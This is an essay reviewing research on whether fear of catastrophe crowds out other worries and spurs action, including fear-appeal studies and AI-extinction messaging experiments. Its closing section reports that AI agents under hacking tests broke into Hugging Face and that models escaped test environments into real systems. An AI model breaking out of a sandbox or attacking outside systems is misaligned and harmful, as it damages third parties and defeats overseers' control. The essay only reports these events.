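A larger study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), had a similar result. It examined nearly 24 million climate tweets from 2018 to 2022 using three lexicons, which are lists that link words to emotions. Fear and other negative emotions became less common in climate tweets during surges of COVID-19. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. The researchers acknowledge that surveys seem to favour the finite pool of attention.

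### Why tweets and surveys disagree

In a survey, people who are thinking about climate change answer the same question as people who haven't thought about it for months, while a collection of climate tweets includes only people who felt like tweeting about it. The average tone of the tweets can therefore change because different people are tweeting, even if nobody's feelings have changed.

Suppose that before the pandemic, frightened members of the public posted 60 of every 100 climate tweets, and scientists and officials posted the other 40 in a neutral tone. When the pandemic arrived, the frightened people were busy with it and posted only 30 climate tweets, while the scientists and officials still posted 40 because it was their job. The total would fall by 30%, the same fall that Smirnov and Hsieh found between 2019 and 2020. The share of fearful tweets would drop from 60% to 43%, even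 though everyone was as worried about climate change as before.

Nobody has shown that this happened, but adding more tweets or lexicons, or controlling for hurricanes and news coverage, can't rule it out. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time and check whether each person's climate tweets became calmer. Even if the tweets did become calmer, some users might have left out fearful words because it seemed tasteless to write about a distant disaster while people were dying in hospitals.

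Spisak and colleagues point out that people may say they are concerned about climate change because it sounds good. That would inflate reported concern in every survey, but it would hide a fall only if people kept saying they were concerned after they had stopped meaning it. Some may have done this, but the Norwegian panel did record a small fall, so answers could still change.

The surveys are better evidence about worry, because respondents report how worried they are, and the tweets and links are better evidence about attention. Read this way, the two kinds of evidence mostly agree, and they support the idea of a limited pool of attention more than that of a limited pool of worry.

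Other research supports the pool of worry somewhat more. Gregersen and colleagues cite a study of Japan after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident, in which people became more anxious about nuclear accidents and less anxious about global warming and food additives. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, but describes the overall evidence on the pool as mixed. The psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh found that British people saw climate change as less severe in 2008 than in 2003, and thought the financial crisis was partly responsible. She later worked with Evensen on the survey that found almost no such effect from COVID-19.

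To reconcile these findings, Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, so that even a pandemic couldn't displace it. If they are right, newer fears should be easier to displace than old ones. Most people have had only a few years to get used to the idea that AI could kill everyone, so worry about it may be more like worry about the climate in 2008 than in 2020, though pandemic studies can't show whether it is.

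### Questions that build in the competition

Some surveys make concerns compete by limiting how many people can name, whether or not worrying about one thing reduces worry about another. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (2023), by Addolorata Marasco and two co-authors, used European surveys conducted in 31 countries between 2012 and 2019, which asked, "Personally, what are the two most important issues you are facing at the moment?" The researchers adapted equations that ecologists use for species competing for food, and classified how each concern affected each of the others at every moment.

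Researchers concluded that a finite pool of worry, in which one concern displaces another, can coexist with affect generalisation, in which one concern raises another. Growing concern about the economy reduced concern about the environment 60.6% of the time, while growing concern about the environment raised concern about the economy 61.7% of the time. Concern about the economy would then be like a predator and concern about the environment like its prey, since foxes reduce the number of rabbits while more rabbits lead to more foxes.

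These numbers are weak evidence that fear for one's job drives out fear for the rainforest and not the other way round, plausible as that is, because the question limits how many issues people can name, as Gallup's does. The classification also depends almost entirely on whether one of the two concerns is rising or falling, which is why the other concerns taken together have the same 60.6% effect on concern about the environment as the economy does. The method therefore doesn't really isolate the economy's effect.

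### Newspapers and legislatures

Newspapers and legislatures often have to drop one subject to make room for another, and political scientists wrote about this long before psychologists tested the pool of worry.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many problems follows a cycle of five stages. At first only specialists and campaigners notice a problem, though it may already be severe. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people enthusiastically demand a solution. In the third stage they learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. In the fourth, some people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, so interest declines, usually as another problem enters its second stage. In the last stage the problem gets little attention apart from brief revivals, but it still tends to get more than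 before the cycle began, because the agencies and laws that people created during the enthusiasm often survive.

Downs thought this cycle happens only to problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many other people, and aren't exciting enough to hold an audience for long. Human extinction would hurt everybody, so it doesn't meet the first condition. The public can still lose interest in it for the third reason, because there is little new to report about an event that hasn't happened. Conservation researchers, including Jarić (2023), have since documented short-lived attention to many global problems. They recommend that campaigners prepare for the brief peaks in attention as well as try to prolong them.

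In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk objected that Downs treated each problem too much in isolation. They described newspapers, television, courts, legislatures and charities as public arenas, each with a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many columns, a news programme only so many minutes and a legislative committee only so many days for hearings. There are far more possible social problems than these arenas can handle, so most get almost no attention. Editors and politicians choose among them partly for drama and novelty. What one arena selects also affects the others, since legislators read newspapers and journalists report on hearings.

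If problems compete for attention, a problem can disappear from the news when something more dramatic comes along, even if it hasn't improved and nobody is bored with it. Rogers, Dearing and Chang argued in *AIDS in the 1980s* (1991) that this model and Downs's don't really conflict. Downs's stages describe how attention to a problem rises and falls, and competition between problems helps to explain why.

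Jian-Hua Zhu tested the competition directly in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992). He described agenda-setting, the process by which news coverage affects which issues the public thinks important, as a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the others lose. Earlier researchers had usually followed one issue at a time, which can't show whether an issue lost ground because people tired of it or because another issue pushed it out. Zhu built a mathematical model of competing issues and applied it to three then-recent ones. Some of them did take attention from each other, but he also found one-way attraction, where attention to one issue increased attention to another.

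Attraction, in which attention to one subject raises attention to another, is consistent with a zero-sum game because only the total has to stay fixed. Suppose a front page has ten stories, and those about a pandemic go from none to four. Stories about the economy might go from two to three because the pandemic has closed the shops. Everything else would then have three places instead of eight. Sisco and colleagues found this pattern in the news and on Twitter. In weeks when COVID-19 got more attention, so did the economy and unemployment, while climate change and terrorism got less.

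The formula for the farmers' worries applies here too. If 20 subjects share a fixed total and vary equally, the average correlation between any two is only about −0.05. A researcher who picked two at random could easily conclude that they didn't compete. Displacement should be easiest to see when one subject suddenly draws enormous attention, as after the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol* in 2014, which killed about 300 people, most of them schoolchildren. Jang and Park examined online news, blogs and tweets for four months after the disaster in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* and found that some subjects displaced others.

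The answer is less clear over longer periods. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, studied American public issues from 1958 to 2020. Thirty years after Zhu's zero-sum paper, they wrote that it was still unsettled whether such issues mainly compete with or help one another.

### Why a front page can be full when a mind isn't

A person's total worry isn't fixed, unlike the space on a newspaper's front page, where a column about a flood can't also hold a report on a murder trial. Someone can be more worried this year than last about everything that concerns them, as many people were in 2020. People can also take on a new worry without losing an old one. A mother whose son is in hospital may spend an afternoon arguing about a bus timetable and remain worried about him throughout.

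Attention is more like the front page, since Joan has perhaps sixteen waking hours and can think hard about only one thing at a time. But most of those hours have nothing to do with public dangers. Suppose she normally spends ten minutes a day thinking about such dangers, including one minute on AI. If a pandemic adds half an hour, she can watch less television and still spend a minute on AI. Her total attention is limited, but the share she gives to threats can grow for a while. That may be why Sisco and colleagues found only small falls in how much people thought about climate change, although the falls on Twitter and Facebook were large.

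Institutions also have some room to take on more subjects. A newspaper can print extra pages, and its website has no page limit. A legislature can sit late or deal with two subjects in one bill. Members of the US Congress tried the latter in 2020, when they proposed an environmental building programme as a remedy for pandemic unemployment. But an editor can choose only one lead story, a committee can't hold two hearings in the same room at the same time, and money spent on one problem from a fixed budget can't be spent on another.

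Warnings about human extinction from AI could displace a legislative hearing on AI fraud without making any voter less worried about fraud. Experiments on the public, such as those by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi on warnings about AI, can detect a change in voters' concern, but a lost hearing would show up only in records of legislation and funding. Voters may also stay worried about extinction for years while newspapers and legislatures ignore it, because worry doesn't put a subject on the agenda until somebody acts on it or an event draws attention to it. In the autumn of 2020, wildfires revived discussion of climate change on Facebook during the pandemic. Wildfires will return most years, but campaigners against extinction can't count on a similar recurring event.

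## Whether fear of catastrophe leads people to act

Joan finds the idea of AI extinction horrible, but she has never written a letter about it. A campaigner might conclude that she isn't frightened enough. Psychologists have tested this reasoning since the 1950s with fear appeals, messages that describe a danger in alarming terms and recommend a way to avoid it. Most of their experiments have dealt with health, where the recommended action might be brushing one's teeth or quitting smoking.

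### How fear might produce action

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three illustrated lectures on dental hygiene. The most frightening lecture showed rotting teeth and diseased gums, and warned that neglect could lead to cancer or blindness. The mildest hardly mentioned such things. A week later, the students reported how they were looking after their teeth. In all three groups, more students had moved closer to the lecture's advice than further from it. The difference was 36 percentage points after the mildest lecture, 22 after the moderately frightening one and 8 after the most frightening.

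Janis and Feshbach thought that the badly frightened students had defended themselves against the lecture. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defences they identified: people may stop paying attention, turn on the person frightening them, or avoid the subject afterwards by forgetting the message or playing down the threat. The man in Norgaard's Norwegian community who held his hands in front of his eyes was describing something similar. Janis later proposed that a moderate amount of fear persuades people best, so a graph of persuasion against fear would look like an upside-down U.

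The psychologist Howard Leventhal suspected that fear and action were partly separate. In 1965 he and two colleagues gave Yale students either a gruesome pamphlet about tetanus or a milder one. The gruesome pamphlet made students more likely to say they would get vaccinated, but no more likely to do it. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and a request to work out when they could go there. About 28% of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who received only general encouragement, though each group had only about 30 people. Leventhal concluded that a frightened person tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, and in parallel tries to control her fear, which she can do without reducing the danger.

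In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers described how people decide whether to protect themselves, in what he called protection motivation theory. His first version multiplied three beliefs:

M = S × P × E

In this model, a person's motivation to act (M) is the product of how bad the harm would be (S), how likely she is to suffer it if she does nothing (P), and how well the recommended action would prevent it (E). Suppose, with invented numbers from 0 to 1, that a smoker rates lung disease 0.8 for severity and 0.5 for likelihood, and quitting 0.9 for effectiveness. His motivation is 0.36. Joan rates extinction 1 for severity and 0.1 for likelihood, but a letter to her representative only 0.001 for effectiveness, so her motivation is 0.0001. A terrifying film that raised her estimate of the likelihood to 0.5 would multiply her motivation by five, but only to 0.0005.

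Experiments didn't support the multiplication, so Rogers revised the theory in 1983. In the new version, people make two appraisals. To appraise the threat, they add its severity to their own vulnerability and subtract whatever they enjoy about the risky behaviour. To appraise their ability to cope, they add response efficacy (the belief that the action would work) to self-efficacy (the belief that they could carry it out) and subtract the drawbacks of acting. Rogers still expected the two appraisals to interact, so that a greater threat would motivate people more if they thought they could cope with it.

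This theory gave little role to fear itself. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger*, the communication researcher Kim Witte brought fear back into the theory with her 1992 extended parallel process model. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they give it no more thought. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear makes them consider whether they can do anything about it. As long as they think they can, more fear makes them more likely to act. But once the threat seems greater than their ability to deal with it, they start managing their fear instead of the danger. They may avoid the subject, decide the danger is exaggerated or get angry with the campaigner. From then on, a more frightening message makes them less likely to act.

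Witte's model fits Joan very well, but it would also fit if she wrote letters, because we could then say that her sense of efficacy was high rather than low. To test the model, researchers have to change people's sense of efficacy and their sense of threat separately and observe the effects.

### Do fear appeals work?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. A positive number means people moved in the direction the message recommended.

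| Type of message | Average effect | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 248 |
| Says that the recommended action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Doesn't say this | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time. It is much easier to frighten people than to change what they think or do. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation.

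Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the upside-down U. In 21 samples that included both a moderately frightening message and a very frightening one, the two worked about equally well, with a difference of −0.05. Messages without a statement about efficacy still had a positive effect, although the pessimistic reading of Witte's model predicts that they would backfire. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there are "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire.

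That conclusion is about averages, and some individual experiments have backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to make the risks of not vaccinating more vivid. Those people became more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Health organisations also disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

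The critics mainly object that few studies have properly tested the interaction between threat and efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared experiments that included an efficacy statement with different experiments that didn't, and the two sets may have differed in other ways. A proper test would randomly vary both threat and efficacy in the same experiment and measure behaviour. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six studies that did this. Across the six, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and information about efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (an effect of 0.71).

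This supports Witte, but six studies are very few for a theory that has guided health campaigns for decades. The two reviews also conflict less than they seem to. Tannenbaum and colleagues coded the content of messages, but many people who saw a message without an efficacy statement probably thought the recommended action would work anyway. A smoker, for example, already knows that quitting would help.

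Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of efficacy separately across 158 comparisons, measuring intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.35 when they told people that the recommended action worked, and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it did. Telling people that they were capable of the action, which is information about self-efficacy, made no difference (0.29 with it and 0.31 without). But only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy by itself, so they couldn't tell whether it matters on its own.

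Most of these experiments measured what people said they intended to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that experiment, people who saw a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw one without it. Leventhal's students had shown the same gap between intention and behaviour with tetanus half a century earlier.

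### A danger nobody can avert alone

A smoker who quits greatly reduces his own risk of lung cancer, whatever other smokers do, but Joan can't reduce her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe on her own. A letter from her would help only if pressure from people like her led the government to regulate AI, and the regulation worked.

Suppose Joan thinks good regulation would halve the risk, from 10% to 5%, and that her letter raises the chance of getting it by one in ten million. The letter then reduces her own chance of being killed by about five in a billion. However much she fears for her own life, that reduction isn't worth the price of a stamp. But it applies to eight billion people, so on these invented numbers the letter would save 40 lives on average. Joan would have a good reason to write if she cared about strangers and reasoned this way, but researchers built the fear-appeal models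 to explain how people protect themselves.

The models could still apply if Joan asks whether letters from many people would work. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term collective efficacy for people's belief that their group can achieve something. Someone who holds this belief strongly might act even though her own contribution is tiny, much as people vote without expecting to decide the election.

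Few experiments have tested fear appeals about dangers that nobody can avert alone. When Bigsby and Albarracín sorted their results by topic, the average effect was 0.06 for messages about the environment, compared with 0.27 for smoking and 0.55 for cancer. This is what we would expect if fear works less well for such dangers. However, only 11 comparisons concerned the environment, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average of 0.24 across 13 samples on the environment and society, close to their average for all topics. The evidence is too limited to say how much weaker fear appeals are for these dangers.

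People also can't learn from extinction as they learn from smaller dangers. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses a theory by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who doubt that emotions directly cause much behaviour. In their account, a driver who frightens himself by overtaking on a bend thinks about what he did and learns not to do it again. He can learn this because he survived and can connect his fear to something he did. Joan has done nothing that she could connect to human extinction caused by AI, and nobody would survive to learn from it.

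The kind of fear may also matter. In a survey of 418 people in Britain, those who felt more fearful about climate change supported climate policies more, and those who felt dread supported them less. The researchers used "dread" to mean an overwhelming fear that comes with a sense that the harm is inevitable, which is narrower than Slovic's use of the word for a quality of hazards. Witte's model would predict this result, since someone who thinks a catastrophe is inevitable has no reason to think a policy would help. But a survey can't show whether dread made people give up on the policies or resulted from their having already given up.

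The climate tournament by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues is a better test, because they assigned people to messages at random and gave everyone the same four measures. One of their 11 interventions was a "doom and gloom" message, which presented bleak facts about the effects of climate change to make people feel bad. The measures were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. The task was to search through pages of numbers, and the researchers paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed.

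The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Other interventions did better on belief and policy support, but the best of them raised belief by only 2.3% and policy support by only 2.6%. None of the 11 interventions made people plant more trees, and several made them plant fewer. Most of the benefits were limited to people who already accepted that climate change was real.

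So fear made people more willing to do something that takes a few seconds, but didn't make them do several minutes of dull work. This doesn't show that fear makes people less willing to act, because some participants had already spent several minutes on an intervention before they reached the tree task and may have been tired of the survey. Sharing might also be more useful than it looks if it leads other people to act, but Vlasceanu and colleagues measured only whether participants were willing to share, not what their friends did afterward.

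### The nuclear freeze

Fear of catastrophe did lead to action on a large scale in the 1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote a short proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She wanted a demand simple enough for ordinary people to understand and support. That November, voters in three districts of western Massachusetts approved the idea, and many town meetings in Vermont soon did the same.

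People had new reasons to be afraid. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had got much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and some American officials talked as though a nuclear war might be survivable. One told a reporter that most people could live through it if they had enough shovels to dig shelters. In June 1982 around a million people gathered in New York to demand a nuclear freeze and disarmament. That autumn, ten states held votes on the freeze and nine approved it.

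In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution in favour of a nuclear freeze by 278 votes to 149. The Senate rejected the proposal later that year. Both votes came before *The Day After* aired, so the film can't have caused the campaign's success in the House. In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, supported a freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it.

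Neither country adopted the freeze. But Reagan began to speak more warmly about arms control, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For those missiles, the treaty went further than a freeze. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters in America and Europe much of the credit. Others give more credit to Gorbachev or to Reagan's own horror of nuclear weapons. Reagan saw *The Day After* before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The campaign probably made it easier for him to negotiate, but we can't know what he would have done without it.

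The campaign shrank quickly after the 1984 election, and in 1987 it merged with an older peace group. Attention to nuclear war had collapsed once before. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64% of Americans named it as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did so in 1964, after the superpowers had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Both declines resemble the later stages of Downs's issue-attention cycle. People had some reason to relax after 1985, when Gorbachev came to power and relations improved. But the number of nuclear warheads worldwide kept rising until 1986, when it peaked at about 70,000.

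The freeze campaign fits the idea that people act when they are frightened and can see something useful to do. Americans had feared nuclear war for decades, and the campaign gave them a clear demand and a local vote on it. But the danger also seemed to grow at about the same time, so we can't separate the effect of a good proposal from the effect of more fear. Even at its height, the campaign got only a small minority to do more than vote. A million demonstrators were less than half a percent of the American population, which is consistent with Fiske's finding that most people supported a freeze and did nothing else.

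Trippenbach and colleagues think nuclear war was easier to campaign on than AI extinction because many older people in 1983 remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. They also count *The Day After* as a success in changing opinion and policy, which is hard to reconcile with the studies Fiske reviewed, in which views on nuclear policy stayed the same. The difference in experience is real, though, and a similar campaign about AI couldn't appeal to such memories.

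### Frightening messages about AI

Research on AI messages has mostly measured what people believe or say they would do. In an October 2025 test, Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth of the six.

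This design only measures which messages people prefer over others. A message about jobs would beat one about extinction if they got 30% and 1% of people to sign a petition, and also if they got 3% and 2%, but a campaigner would draw very different conclusions from the two cases. People may also be poor judges of what would move them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme might produce less political action than we would expect from its score.

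Three messages are also very few for judging a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average from about zero to below zero. A better-written message about extinction might have raised that theme's score too, but the theme did consistently poorly across the population, which suggests that wording wasn't the only problem.

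Trippenbach and colleagues wanted the test to support a political strategy. They work for two organisations concerned with the effects of AI and for Blue State, a campaign agency, and they think the risk of extinction is real. They argue that campaigns about jobs and children could lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but admit that such campaigns might produce only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. They had already argued from psychology that extinction messages fail, and they present the test as confirming this, though their political aim doesn't make the results wrong.

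One weak part of that argument is the claim that reminders of death make people defensive, so that most people will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The claim is based on terror management theory, which concerns how people cope with knowing that they will die. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions and found support for none of them. Messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 on the day people saw them and 0.35 when researchers measured the outcome more than two weeks later. The first figure is lower than the 0.34 for messages that didn't mention death, so mentioning death may reduce the immediate effect, but people didn't reject the messages.

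In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising work on preventing them, and one moved from the dangers to the hopeful work. The article covering only the dangers raised people's estimates of the risk most. 9% of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

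All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more convinced that regulation would work. This is roughly what Rogers and Witte would expect, since support depended on efficacy as well as fear. The frightening article did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to somebody about the risks.

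The experiment measured beliefs, policy support and intentions, but not behaviour. It used only one article for each tone, so something about the articles other than tone could explain the differences. It also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes it more likely that some positive results arose by chance.

Other studies of AI messages have measured awareness or concern but not action. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that mass media items made Americans and Dutch people more aware of the risk. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about AI affected people's concern through how vivid they seemed. Readers found stories about groups of victims more vivid than stories about one person, the reverse of what the early research on identifiable victims would suggest.

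Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience before and after an event about the risk of extinction from AI. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

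The change was smaller than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Most of the change came from people who knew little about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

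The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and only 89 of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise, and it reached 96% afterwards. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were supposed to, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also one of the two researchers measuring the effect of his own talk.

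The survey measured belief and stated priority within about an hour of the talk, so it can't show whether anyone kept the new estimate. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask what people intended to do. A researcher could test whether people act by giving half of the next audience a letter addressed to their representative and asking them to choose a day to post it, much as Leventhal gave his students a map. The researcher would then count how many letters arrived from each half.

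## How the public weighs AI extinction against AI's present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that people who start thinking about the end of humanity will care less about biased software or AI-assisted fraud. This argument assumes that the two concerns are what economists call substitutes, so that a rise in one lowers the other. The concerns could instead be complements and rise together, or one could change without affecting the other.

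### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is based on three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, but everyone came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

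Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with the opening lines of the stories. One group read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another read about its immediate harms to society, and the third read about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

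Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The June experiment used all three questions.

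The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings. A P value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would pass that threshold by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
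| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
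| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about catastrophe rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing one on the five-point scale. They didn't rate it less capable of causing immediate harm, and in February they rated it slightly more capable of doing so. The February result fits affect generalisation, the spread of fear from one danger to others.

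Only the May experiment suggests that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. Participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment found a small rise. The unadjusted P value for that rise (0.45) implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the June result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's but is compatible with a fall of 0.1 or 0.2. Half of the May participants were British, and each person in May rated one statement of each kind, while people in June rated them all. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, or the May result may have been due to chance. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a scale that spans nine points, which would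 be a small effect even if it were real.

In the June ratings, people thought AI less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if we take the ratings literally, since existential harm includes the death of everyone. The scale may be part of the reason. Someone who gives mass job losses an 8 for impact can give extinction no more than a 10. People may also be as insensitive to scope here as they were when researchers asked them about drowning birds.

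### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi write about "concern", but their three questions measured people's beliefs about what AI might do and how much it would matter, not how worried people were. A person could keep those beliefs and still spend less time thinking about deepfakes.

Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, so they could rate every one a 9. In the first two experiments they ranked some outcomes as well, but Hoes and Gilardi used the ratings to test for distraction. Ranking outcomes by impact or likelihood is also different from deciding which ones a government should spend money on.

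Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, but people followed the AI news of 2026 for months. An effect too small to detect after five headlines might build up over hundreds, or people might get used to the headlines. The studies of *The Day After* suggest that a burst of attention to a catastrophe fades within weeks, but nobody has followed up with Hoes and Gilardi's participants.

Concern about immediate harms was high from the start. That can't have hidden a large distraction effect, because the ratings had plenty of room to fall. But if Evensen and colleagues are right that some worries become permanent, well-known harms such as job losses and misinformation may be the hardest to displace. Harms that few people have heard of might be easier to displace.

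The comparison with people who read nothing also misses one way that stories about extinction could distract from present harms. In a newspaper, a story about extinction takes the space of another story. Suppose five headlines about AI fraud would raise readers' concern about fraud by 0.2 points. If an editor prints five headlines about extinction instead, that concern ends up 0.2 points lower than it would have been, even though reading about extinction didn't reduce it. To measure this loss, we would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms.

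Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release than in the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence that long-term risks don't distract individuals from present ones, but leaves open whether they divert funding and regulators' attention.

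### The break-in and the resignation

When Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments, large numbers of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes were still mostly a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their testing while adding safeguards.

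On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at the two companies, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Coxon gave interviews the same day, and his warning led the news at major outlets. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026), though fewer people saw it because one person can account for several views.

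Earlier warnings got much less attention than Coxon's post. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with a post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint. Leike's post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about one million views in the first 48 hours. Both men arguably had as much standing to warn people as Coxon did.

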